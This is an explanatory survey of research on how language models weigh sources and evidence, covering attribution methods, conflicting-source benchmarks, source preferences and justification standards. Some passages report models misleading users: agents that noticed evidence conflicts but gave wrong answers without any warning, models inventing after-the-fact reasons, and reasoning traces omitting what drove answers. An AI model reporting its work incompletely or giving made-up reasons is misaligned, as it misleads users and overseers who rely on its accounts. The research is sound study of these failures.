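A piece of information can make an answer more reliable without counting as influential. Suppose a model correctly answers 1869 in 80% of samples without an encyclopaedia passage and in 99% with it, so the passage cuts the error rate from 20% to 1%. If a test draws four samples without the passage, the answer 1869 will appear in at least three of them about 82% of the time, and the passage will then count as non-influential.

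The test also misses cases where a suggestion changes the model's answer but the model doesn't adopt the suggestion. For example, if a user suggests a wrong date and this leads the model to correct a different mistake, the test counts the suggestion as non-influential.

Four samples show what a model usually does, which may differ from what it did in one reply. For example, Qwen3-8B didn't recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in a question and relied on a search result in its reasoning. It gave the same answer in three of four samples without the search result, so the test counted crediting the search as a false attribution. That credit may still have been correct for the original reply.

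Removing passages one at a time can miss the influence of redundant sources. If two passages give 1869 as the year the canal opened, the model can still read the date after either one is removed, so neither counts as influential. Finding their joint effect requires removing them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of passages. Testing two passages separately already takes eight extra replies per answer.

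### Scoring every sentence in a prompt

For long prompts, *ContextCite* removes many sentences at once. The researchers split the supplied text into sentences, delete a random selection and compute the probability that the model would still write its original statement. After repeating this with different selections, they fit a formula that predicts the probability, *p*, from the sentences that remain:

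ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, and each *w* is that sentence's influence score. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most scores to zero, which keeps the number of runs low. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would take 98.

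Because the method uses probabilities, it can detect reinforcement. In the encyclopaedia example, a rise in probability from 80% to 99% gives the passage a score of about 3.2, even though the removal test would usually classify it as non-influential. Random deletion also helps with redundant passages. About a quarter of the selections leave out both passages that give the date, and the probability drops in those runs, so both can receive credit.

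The method's formula adds up the separate effects of sentences, so it can misjudge sentences that matter only in combination. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) computes scores with a smaller stand-in model, but the smaller the stand-in, the less closely its scores match those of the original. Others could be computed from attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. A model has many components called attention heads, each of which produces its own attention weights, and averaging these across all heads works well for some models and badly for others.

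Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, run deletion experiments on a set of training examples to learn how much each attention head should count. They can then use attention weights to score each source's influence on a new answer without deleting anything. These scores were about as accurate as those from methods that run many deletions for every answer.

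These methods show which sentences affected the answer without relying on the model's account of its sources. The activation swaps in Llama show what led the model to add a citation. Applying both kinds of test to the same replies would show how often a model cites a document that had no effect on its answer.

### Claims from training data

If a model credits the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but the prompt contains no encyclopaedia text, researchers can't test the source's influence by removing it from the prompt. Training-data attribution instead looks for the claim's origin in the documents used to train the model. One family of methods estimates how a prediction would have changed if a document had been missing from training. To avoid retraining the model, these methods use copies of it saved during training, or gradients, which measure how each example pushes the model's parameters.

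A second approach searches the training documents for those that support the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test of this approach from 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented people, places and events. They trained nine open models further on the articles, then asked the models short questions about the articles' contents. Because the facts were invented, a model that answered correctly had almost certainly learned the answer from these articles.

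For each reply, a search method ranks all candidate documents. Recall@10 is the percentage of replies for which a correct source appears among the top ten. To make the task harder, the researchers added "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but lack the facts needed for the answer. They also disguised some questions.

Their best method is a ranker trained to match replies with the articles that shaped them and to reject anti-documents. It can use the model's activations as well as the text. The table compares it with the best of eleven existing search methods for each model and type of question.

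| Form of the question | Best existing method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Mean | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The ranker did better in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question form. It had an advantage because it was trained on replies about other articles in the same collection, while most existing methods were not. Even so, the source was missing from its top ten for nearly half the replies.

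Real training data would be much harder to search because it is far larger than 3,537 articles and outsiders usually can't see it. The opening date of the Suez Canal also appears in many documents, so leaving out any one of them would probably not change the answer. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence of support, not proof that a document caused the answer. Such a search could give a user documents to check the date against, but it couldn't confirm that the model got the date from the *Britannica*.

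## Which evidence does a model rely on when sources disagree?

The removal test shows whether one piece of information changed an answer. When sources in a prompt contradict each other, researchers also want to know what determines which one the model follows. Suppose one archivist says the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and another says 1867. The prompt also states that seven of the first archivist's last eight reports proved correct, compared with four of the second's. When asked, a model may name the first archivist as more reliable, yet base its answer on something else, such as which archivist the prompt mentions last.

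In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measure cue identification and cue influence separately. Their term "cue" means any feature that bears on how far to believe a claim, such as a source's track record. Cue identification is whether a model can report the cue correctly when asked about it. Cue influence is how much the model's choice changes when the researchers change only that cue.

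### The history swap

The researchers tested 13 models on the benchmark's 500 fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, later reports describe where it was at noon, and the model has to choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00.

To test the influence of track records, the researchers have two observers disagree about the binder. In one version, the first observer has been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the second in four of eight. In the other version, they exchange the two records and leave the rest of the text alone. The measure is

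history-swap effect = share choosing the second observer's claim when he has the better record − share choosing it when he has the worse one

If a model chose the second observer's claim in 60% of scenarios when he had the better record and in 27% when he had the worse one, the effect would be 33 percentage points. The researchers also ask the model which observer has the better record, in a separate request that doesn't include its other replies.

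The table shows results for seven of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last four columns give percentage-point changes in choice.

| Model | Identifies better source | History swap | Independent evidence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
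| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models nearly always identify the better source, but the effect of the swap ranges from 0 to 100 points. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer who had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B's 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, so its choice can't have changed in any of the 300 scenarios.

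Failure to identify the better source doesn't explain the small effects. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the better source in both versions, its swap effect was 33.1 points, compared with 33.0 across all scenarios. The identification scores overstate some models' ability to compare sources, because they cover only observers with unequal records. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this 32% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B almost never did. But GPT-5.4 gave an observer's exact score 95% of the time, and its swap effect was still only 6.3 points.

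The models also understood the scenarios well enough to answer when the evidence was clear. After the researchers added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, every model in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

### Independent reports, event time and text order

Two people who say the same thing provide more evidence if each saw it than if both are repeating one observation. The "independent evidence" column shows how much a model's choices changed when two messages came from separate records instead of the same one.

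Another test adds evidence in steps. First, one messenger passes on one observer's record. Next, the same messenger repeats the message. In the third step, a second messenger repeats it instead, and in the last step, the second messenger passes on a separate record. The table shows how much the choice changes at each step, in points.

| Model | Same message twice | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
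|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

The messengers pass on the records faithfully, so the first two steps add no evidence. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to these steps but responded strongly to the separate record. Claude Opus 4.7's choices changed as much over the first two steps combined (17.3 + 9.7 = 27.0) as they did in response to the separate record. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a report when it appeared twice, although repetition is no reason to doubt it.

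A separate record changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points here but by only 0.7 in the first test. The first test also varied whether both observers had good records or chance-level ones, which changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points. When one cue determines nearly every choice, the other cues can change few of them. Each effect therefore applies to a particular kind of scenario, and the model may give the same cue more or less weight in others.

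The event-time test varies when the reported event took place. The trusted record is from 10:00, so a sighting of the binder at 12:00 can show that someone moved it after that record, while one at 08:00 can't. Switching between the two times changed GPT-6 Sol's choices almost every time and Claude Opus 4.7's about a quarter of the time.

The order of the paragraphs, by contrast, is not evidence of where the binder is, but it still had a large effect on some models. A negative number in the text-order column means that the model favoured the last claim, as Qwen3.5-27B often did. InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, favoured the first claim by 39.4 points.

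### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether added text could change these effects in three Qwen models. None of the additions contained new evidence. One was irrelevant text of about the same length as the others. Another restated in prose the track records, the origin of each message and the times, and a third set out the same facts as a ledger. The last added to the ledger an instruction to consider each source's track record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to decide by text order alone.

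The table gives the history-swap effect on all 500 scenarios.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, restating the facts helped and the rule helped much more, while the ledger format made no clear difference. The rule names track records as something to consider, so part of the increase may come from the models following that instruction. The increase still shows that these models could use the records but mostly didn't until they were instructed to.

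The smallest model never responded to track records, but the rule raised its response to a separate record from 36.2 to 58.2 points. In Qwen3.5-27B, irrelevant text alone cut the effect of text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so a model can improve in this respect without guidance about evidence.

### Why a larger effect isn't automatically better

Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the history-swap column as a ranking with GPT-6 Sol at the top, and the binder example shows why. Suppose the trusted record puts the binder in the upper cabinet, the observer with the better track record says it is now in the lower one, and the other observer says it hasn't moved. If the track records reflect the observers' true reliability, the better observer's report multiplies the odds of a move by (7/8) ÷ (1/8) = 7. The other observer is right half the time, so his report doesn't change the odds.

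Whether the binder has probably moved then depends on how often people move binders. If the chance of a move was below one in eight before the reports, the binder is probably still in the upper cabinet, whichever location the better observer reports. The right choice would then be the same in both versions, and the right swap effect would be 0. If the chance was one in two, the right effect would be 100. The scenario doesn't give this chance, and both reports leave out part of the binder's identifier, which is a reason to trust them less. The researchers therefore don't mark either choice as correct.

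The size of an effect is also a poor measure of how strongly a model weighs a cue, because the model has to pick one of two places. A slight preference for the better record would produce an effect of 100 if nothing else favored either place. The effect could be 0 even when the cue changed the model's probabilities considerably, as long as the same place remained more probable.

A model that responds strongly to claims about a source's reliability can also be easier to mislead. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the researchers attributed a wrong answer to a source and described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed the source 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%, while GPT-5.4's rate changed little. Gemma made more mistakes, but a source that really was right 90% of the time would deserve a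 lot of weight, and the prompt gave the model no way to check the figure.

For numerical answers, researchers can measure influence on a scale with a more natural reference point. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives a model one source's estimate *a* and other sources' estimates with a mean of *c*, and compares them with the model's own estimate *ŷ*:

Source Preference Index = (*ŷ* − *c*) ÷ (*a* − *c*)

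An index of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the single source. If three sources give 100 and a fourth gives 140, the plain average is 110 and the index is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A model that treats all four as equally reliable and independent should therefore score 0.25, and any other score would be worse.

Independence can matter by degrees too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for *k* reports whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and have a correlation of *ρ*:

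equivalent number of independent reports = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, so counting them as three overstates the evidence and counting them as one understates it. Telling a model to ignore repeated reports from a shared source could therefore make it discount partly independent reports too much. In the binder scenarios, counting repeated reports once is right because the messengers add no information or errors of their own.

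### Which kinds of source models prefer

Most documents come with no record of how accurate their source has been, so a model may have to judge a source by its name or type. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models do this in *Whose Facts Win?*. They made up 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, such as two birth dates for the same person. They also made up the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. Neither fact in a pair was more plausible than the other, and the sources couldn't have appeared in the models' training data.

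The researchers first record the probability that a model gives to one of two conflicting answers when neither has a source, then add the sources and record it again. The difference is the source preference. For example, if the probability of one birth date rises from 50% to 70% when a civil registry supports it and a social media user supports the other, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers present each pair in both orders so that any tendency to choose the first answer cancels out.

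In the models' combined ranking, government sources came first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. All the models preferred a fact with a source to one without. They also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A source's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

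*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it even when nothing in the conversation confirms that origin, so a false label can also have this influence.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared the answers with the models' choices in 195 cases, 15 contrasts for each model. In 139 cases the stated preference had the same direction as the choices and was stronger. In 38 cases, about one in five, it had the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured facts from younger people but named older people as more credible when asked. Asking the models directly would therefore have revealed most of the broad pattern but misled the researchers about a fair number of individual preferences.

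The prompts gave no real basis for choosing either fact, but most models rarely declined to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without sources. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest average without sources, 59%.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

The preference for government sources disappeared when the researchers repeated the other side's fact. They set one government table against social media users in three ways:

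- Two different users each had a table with the same fact. All the models now preferred the users' fact, and the average change was 33.9 points.
- One table named both users as its sources. The models still preferred the government's fact, and the average change was only 6.2 points.
- The same table from the same user appeared twice. All the models preferred the repeated fact, and the average change was 30.0 points.

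Two users provide more support than one, but naming a second user made little difference unless the text was also repeated. Printing the same user's table twice had nearly the full effect, even though it added no support. Anyone who can get several copies of a false claim into a model's search results could exploit this.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, hardly responded to a repeated message in the binder scenarios. Those scenarios specify which record each message comes from, which may make the repetition easier to discount. Schuster and colleagues also tested older models and measured probabilities without step-by-step reasoning.

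Telling models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced fact that conflicted with a government source from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model's preference for the government source fell less, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

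The method makes a model consistent with its earlier preferences, whether or not they were sensible. Schuster and colleagues decline to say how a model should rank sources, since institutions can be wrong and individuals can know better.

### Trust in a source in Turkish

Trust in a source can also affect how firmly someone passes on its claim. Turkish grammar shows this through two common past-tense endings, which linguists write as *-DI* and *-mIş*. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* ("Ahmet saw Ali") traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed the event or is sure of it, while *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* suggests that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone.

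Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". The speaker heard the news from someone else in both sentences, so only trust in the source should differ. People used the verb ending *-DI* in 48.5% of their answers for trusted sources and 36.5% for less trusted ones. They used *-mIş* in 23.1% of answers for trusted sources and 33.9% for less trusted ones, and the remaining answers used neither ending.

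The researchers gave 200 such sentences to ten models, most of them small and several trained specially on Turkish. When the prompt left the choice of wording open, no model used either ending in more than 64.5% of its replies. Gemma 3 27B used *-DI* in 98.5% of its usable replies for trusted sources and 88.9% for less trusted ones, a small shift in the same direction as people's. Orbita shifted the opposite way, from 67.5% to 81.5%. When the prompt asked for the past tense, only Gemma 3 27B showed a statistically significant shift.

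In a third format, the models chose between two completed words. Most shifted in the human direction, but no model's shift was significant after correction for the number of models. This is limited evidence that the models differ from people, because even a shift as large as people's wasn't significant. Among people's answers with either ending, *-DI* fell from 67.7% to 51.8%, or about 16 points. Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned on Turkish also shifted by 16 points, from 60% to 44%, but its result came from too few sentences to reach significance, with only 100 of each kind compared with 1,500 human answers.

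The format may also have distorted the choices, because *-DI* was option A and *-mIş* was option B. A model that tends to choose A would appear to prefer *-DI*. The clearer difference is that no model showed a reliable shift in all three formats. The study did not include the latest commercial models, which may behave differently.

### Agents whose evidence contradicts what they know

A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. This happens often to agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. An agent may find evidence against its first belief, and its user will usually see only the final answer.

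In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of a model and agent software. In one experiment, they gave agents factual questions with two passages that either agreed on the right answer or contradicted each other. The GPT-5 agent was 58.4% accurate when the passages agreed and 3.2% accurate when they conflicted. Accuracy for the other three agents with results fell by between 36 and 61 percentage points.

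A second experiment used harder research questions on which the model had confidently given a wrong answer before it had any tools. Sun and colleagues scored three kinds of behaviour:

- *Identify* is how well an agent's notes about a conflict or gap in its knowledge, made before the final answer, distinguish these questions from a comparison set.
- *Solve* is how often an agent that noticed a problem made a new tool call afterwards and finished without repeating a call or running out of steps.
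- *Escalate* is how often a wrong final answer told the user that something was uncertain.

Claude Code, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% on Identify for BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It got 55% of the 116 questions right, and none of its about 52 wrong answers mentioned any uncertainty. Recognising a problem during the search evidently didn't lead the agent to warn the user.

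The data can't show how much a false belief harms accuracy, because the questions on which the agents' first belief was wrong are different from the comparison questions. In some question sets, the agents did better when their first belief had been wrong. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, Claude Code correctly answered 82% of the questions on which its first belief was wrong and 56% of the others, but the first group had only 11 questions.

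Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, the share of wrong answers with a warning (Escalate) rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for the GPT-5 agent and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2% for the GPT-5 agent and from 8.3% to 3.7% for Claude Code, but they didn't test whether these drops were larger than chance would produce. Escalate also counts only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the agents had begun to attach the same warnings to right ones. If they had, the warnings would be little help in deciding which answers to check.

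## What standard does a model apply when it justifies an answer?

A model's justification standard includes more than which source it follows when sources conflict. A model may state one standard when asked, use another in the reasons it gives, and follow a third in its answers.

In an invented case, a researcher asks a model what evidence it needs before accepting a claim about a treatment, and it answers that it needs randomised controlled trials. Asked whether zinc tablets shorten a cold, it accepts the claim and explains that several studies agree. When the researcher varies the prompt, the model accepts the claim if a small pilot study is attributed to the World Health Organization (WHO), but rejects it if a large randomised trial is attributed to an anonymous internet user. Its answers depend on the attributed source, which is neither the standard it stated nor the reason it gave for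 accepting the claim.

*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) varied the same two features on real models. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then saw a counter-claim. Its source had four levels, from a Reddit user to the WHO, and its evidence had four, from a small pilot study to a multi-site randomised trial. When the evidence was weak, raising the source's authority alone moved the ratings further. This may be reasonable, since the WHO is a better guide to health than Reddit. It would conflict with a stated standard that counted only trials, but Qi and Lerman didn't ask the models to state a standard.

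Their main score can't identify the standard either:

trust elasticity = shift towards the counter-claim ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

A two-point shift scores 0.5 for both a WHO pilot study, 2 ÷ (4 × 1), and a Reddit user's trial, 2 ÷ (1 × 4), so the score alone can't show whether a model responds to authority or to evidence. That requires the shifts for each combination of source and study type.

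### What would justify a model's answer

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In an example of the kind he used, John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but there is a sheep elsewhere in the field, out of sight. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right only by luck.

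Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a doctor who correctly recognises a rash 95% of the time would be justified even if she couldn't say how she does it. Others hold that the believer must have access to her reasons and be able to give them. You can test a model's reliability by counting its right answers. Testing its reasons is harder, because you need to know what they are and whether the answer depends on them.

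*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveys 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on whether they agree with each.

| Definition | A model knows a claim if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, without contradiction | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
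| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | The model probably has true beliefs about the claim and about relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

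Whether a model passes can depend on which definition of knowledge is used. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The researchers concluded that it fails the true-belief definition because these answers contradict each other. It passes the justified-true-belief definition because, when asked to explain step by step, it gave correct reasons for classing the platypus as a mammal.

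Both verdicts are open to question. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a fair generalisation, and a person who knew about the platypus might still say it. The explanation shows that Llama can produce a good rationale on request, but not that its answer depended on one.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that models have only the reliabilist kind of justification. In Hila's account, reflective knowledge requires an agent to understand why a claim counts as true or, failing that, to evaluate consistently how reliable its sources are. He argues that models do neither and only pass on information that people have already justified. He worries that people who rely on such answers will stop seeking their own reasons.

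One can reply that a model sometimes works out a problem whose answer nobody had already justified. If it gives its premises, and its conclusion changes when someone changes a premise, the stated reasons function as reasons should. Fierro and colleagues list four possible justifications for a model's belief: a link to its training data, a chain of reasoning, citations, and a calibrated probability. Hila could accept a calibrated probability as mere reliability, and a link to the training data gives a reason to the researcher, not to the model, so the serious candidates are reasoning and citations.

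Hila might still object that the model doesn't understand its reasons. But if understanding requires more than using reasons correctly and revising a conclusion when they fail, no test of a model's answers could show whether it understands. This reply is persuasive only for answers that pass tests of those two abilities, so testing is needed to find out which answers it covers.

### Keeping belief, knowledge and fact apart

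Different questions call for different evidence. A model should cite trials to justify a claim that zinc shortens colds, and the user's statements to justify a claim that the user believes it does. A model that confuses the two claims applies the wrong standard, even if its medical knowledge is good.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark to test this. Its 13,000 questions apply 13 tasks to 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. Some ask whether a statement is true. Others have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the answer is yes even if X is false. A third-person version asks about someone else's belief, such as Mary's. Further tasks concern knowledge, which differs from belief because nobody can know something false.

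The 15 models in the original study correctly confirmed that a third person held a false belief 80.7% of the time, but only 54.4% of the time when the user held it. The researchers concluded that the models had no robust grasp of the rule that knowledge requires truth.

The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. For third-person beliefs, the drop was only 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones. The newer models could therefore tell belief from truth when the believer was someone else, but with users they tended to correct the claim instead of confirming the belief.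 In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), co-author James Zou says that models designed for reasoning were still inconsistent.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) suggests that much of the failure comes from models answering a different question from the one asked. Nguyen and Salim repeated the first-person task with ten open models, using "believe" and 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower for false claims, and with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

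The retest then added instructions to the prompt. For four expressions of belief, including "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no instruction, 37.2% when the prompt required the model to check the facts, and 80.7% when the prompt forbade checking. The models could evidently confirm a belief in most cases. But the correct answer to every question was "yes", so part of the gain could come from the instruction making models more willing to agree. Questions such as "Do I not believe X?" would distinguish that willingness from the ability to confirm a belief. The retest also included no closed commercial models, so it is unknown whether the newest of those still fail.

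### Does confidence follow the evidence?

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models change their confidence as Bayesian confirmation theory requires. Let P(H) be the probability of a claim H before some evidence E, and P(H | E) its probability afterwards. Then:

- E confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H).
- E disconfirms H if P(H | E) < P(H).
- E is irrelevant to H if P(H | E) = P(H).

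The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows the average stated confidence as a percentage. "Lucky" evidence leads to the right answer through guesswork or vague memory in science questions, and through faulty working in maths questions.

| Evidence | Expected effect | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5, maths | GPT-4o, maths |
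|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 85.1 | 92.5 | 74.0 | 92.4 |
| Original explanation | Rise | 94.3 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Explanation for another question | No change | 71.4 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 89.0 |
| False version of the original | Fall | 82.7 | 87.5 | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Original plus contradictions | Less than the original | 94.5 | 97.7 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Lucky | Little or no rise | 83.5 | 90.2 | 98.8 | 83.0 |

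Good evidence raised confidence in every case. Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions by 14 points and its accuracy by the same amount, from 67% to 53%. The lower confidence was therefore warranted, though the evidence should have affected neither. Adding contradictions to a good science explanation did not change GPT-3.5's confidence. In maths, faulty working that ended in the right answer raised its confidence almost as much as correct working did.

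The most striking apparent departure from the Bayesian rule is in maths, where GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% when it received false working, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. This may not break the rule, because the rule concerns confidence in one fixed claim, and the researchers recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If the false working led GPT-3.5 to adopt a new answer, the theory would predict high confidence in that answer. A stricter test would compare the probability the model gives the same answer before and after it receives the evidence.

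On science questions, both models also stated higher confidence when the evidence was more credible, detailed, recent or experimental, as the theory requires. Both models are old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

A model's standard also shows in what makes it withdraw a claim. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 open models to judge true statements such as "Pentobarbital is indicated for the treatment of insomnia". They then put 100 statements about invented things at the start of the prompt, such as "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers", and asked again. Although the added statements were not evidence against the true ones, the models often withdrew more than half of the true statements they had accepted. Statements about well-known fiction generally caused fewer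 withdrawals than statements about newly invented names. The count includes replies that a statement was "neither true nor false", so some withdrawals may reflect confusion about whether the prompt was still describing the real world.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) similarly reports that adding a fabricated citation to a true claim made all seven models tested more likely to deny it, though legal claims were resistant to this effect.

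### Sorting reasons and testing them

A researcher can identify the standard a model applies by collecting many of its justifications and coding each by type. The categories can come from research on people, which distinguishes justification by authority, by multiple sources and by personal judgement. Two coders should label a sample independently to check whether the categories are clear enough to use. Nguyen and Salim, for example, labelled 200 chains of reasoning by hand before relying on a language model's labels. Agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

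The categories may need to change to fit what models write. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines 1,741 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The researchers drew their categories from the traces instead of fixing them in advance. Models either cited a known rule about assertion or reinterpreted the sentence so that it made sense. Citing a rule about assertion doesn't fit neatly under authority, multiple sources or personal judgement.

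Coding a model's justifications shows what it appeals to, but that may not be what produced its answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models changed correct answers under prompts that mentioned no other person. When asked why, some cited other people or a consensus, which can't have been the cause. Most gave reasons about the content of the question, and the study treats these too as largely made up after the fact.

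A researcher can check a reason as Rastogi did with the film profiles, by changing what it cites and asking again. For the zinc claim, suitable changes would be:

| Type of reason | Example | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "The WHO recommends it" | Attribute the same finding to an unknown author |
| Multiple sources | "Three trials agree" | Replace two trials with repeats of the third |
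| Own reasoning | "Zinc stops the virus from multiplying" | Add a finding that it doesn't |

If the answer stays the same after repeated runs, the stated reason probably wasn't needed. If it changes, the researcher should also try an irrelevant edit of similar size.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of check for behaviour found in ordinary conversations. In one example, a function in a computer program had inputs called "max" and "min" but could return values above "max". Gemma 3 27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When an automated investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the original names had misled the model.

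The researchers still rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than the investigator's written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. When they trained models to predict such effects on their own replies, the models improved, including in settings the training hadn't covered. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text gave mixed results.

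### Do reasoning traces name what determined the answer?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for a reasoning trace to be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. A complete trace states every critical cause of the answer. The most common experiment tests completeness by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases where the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint.

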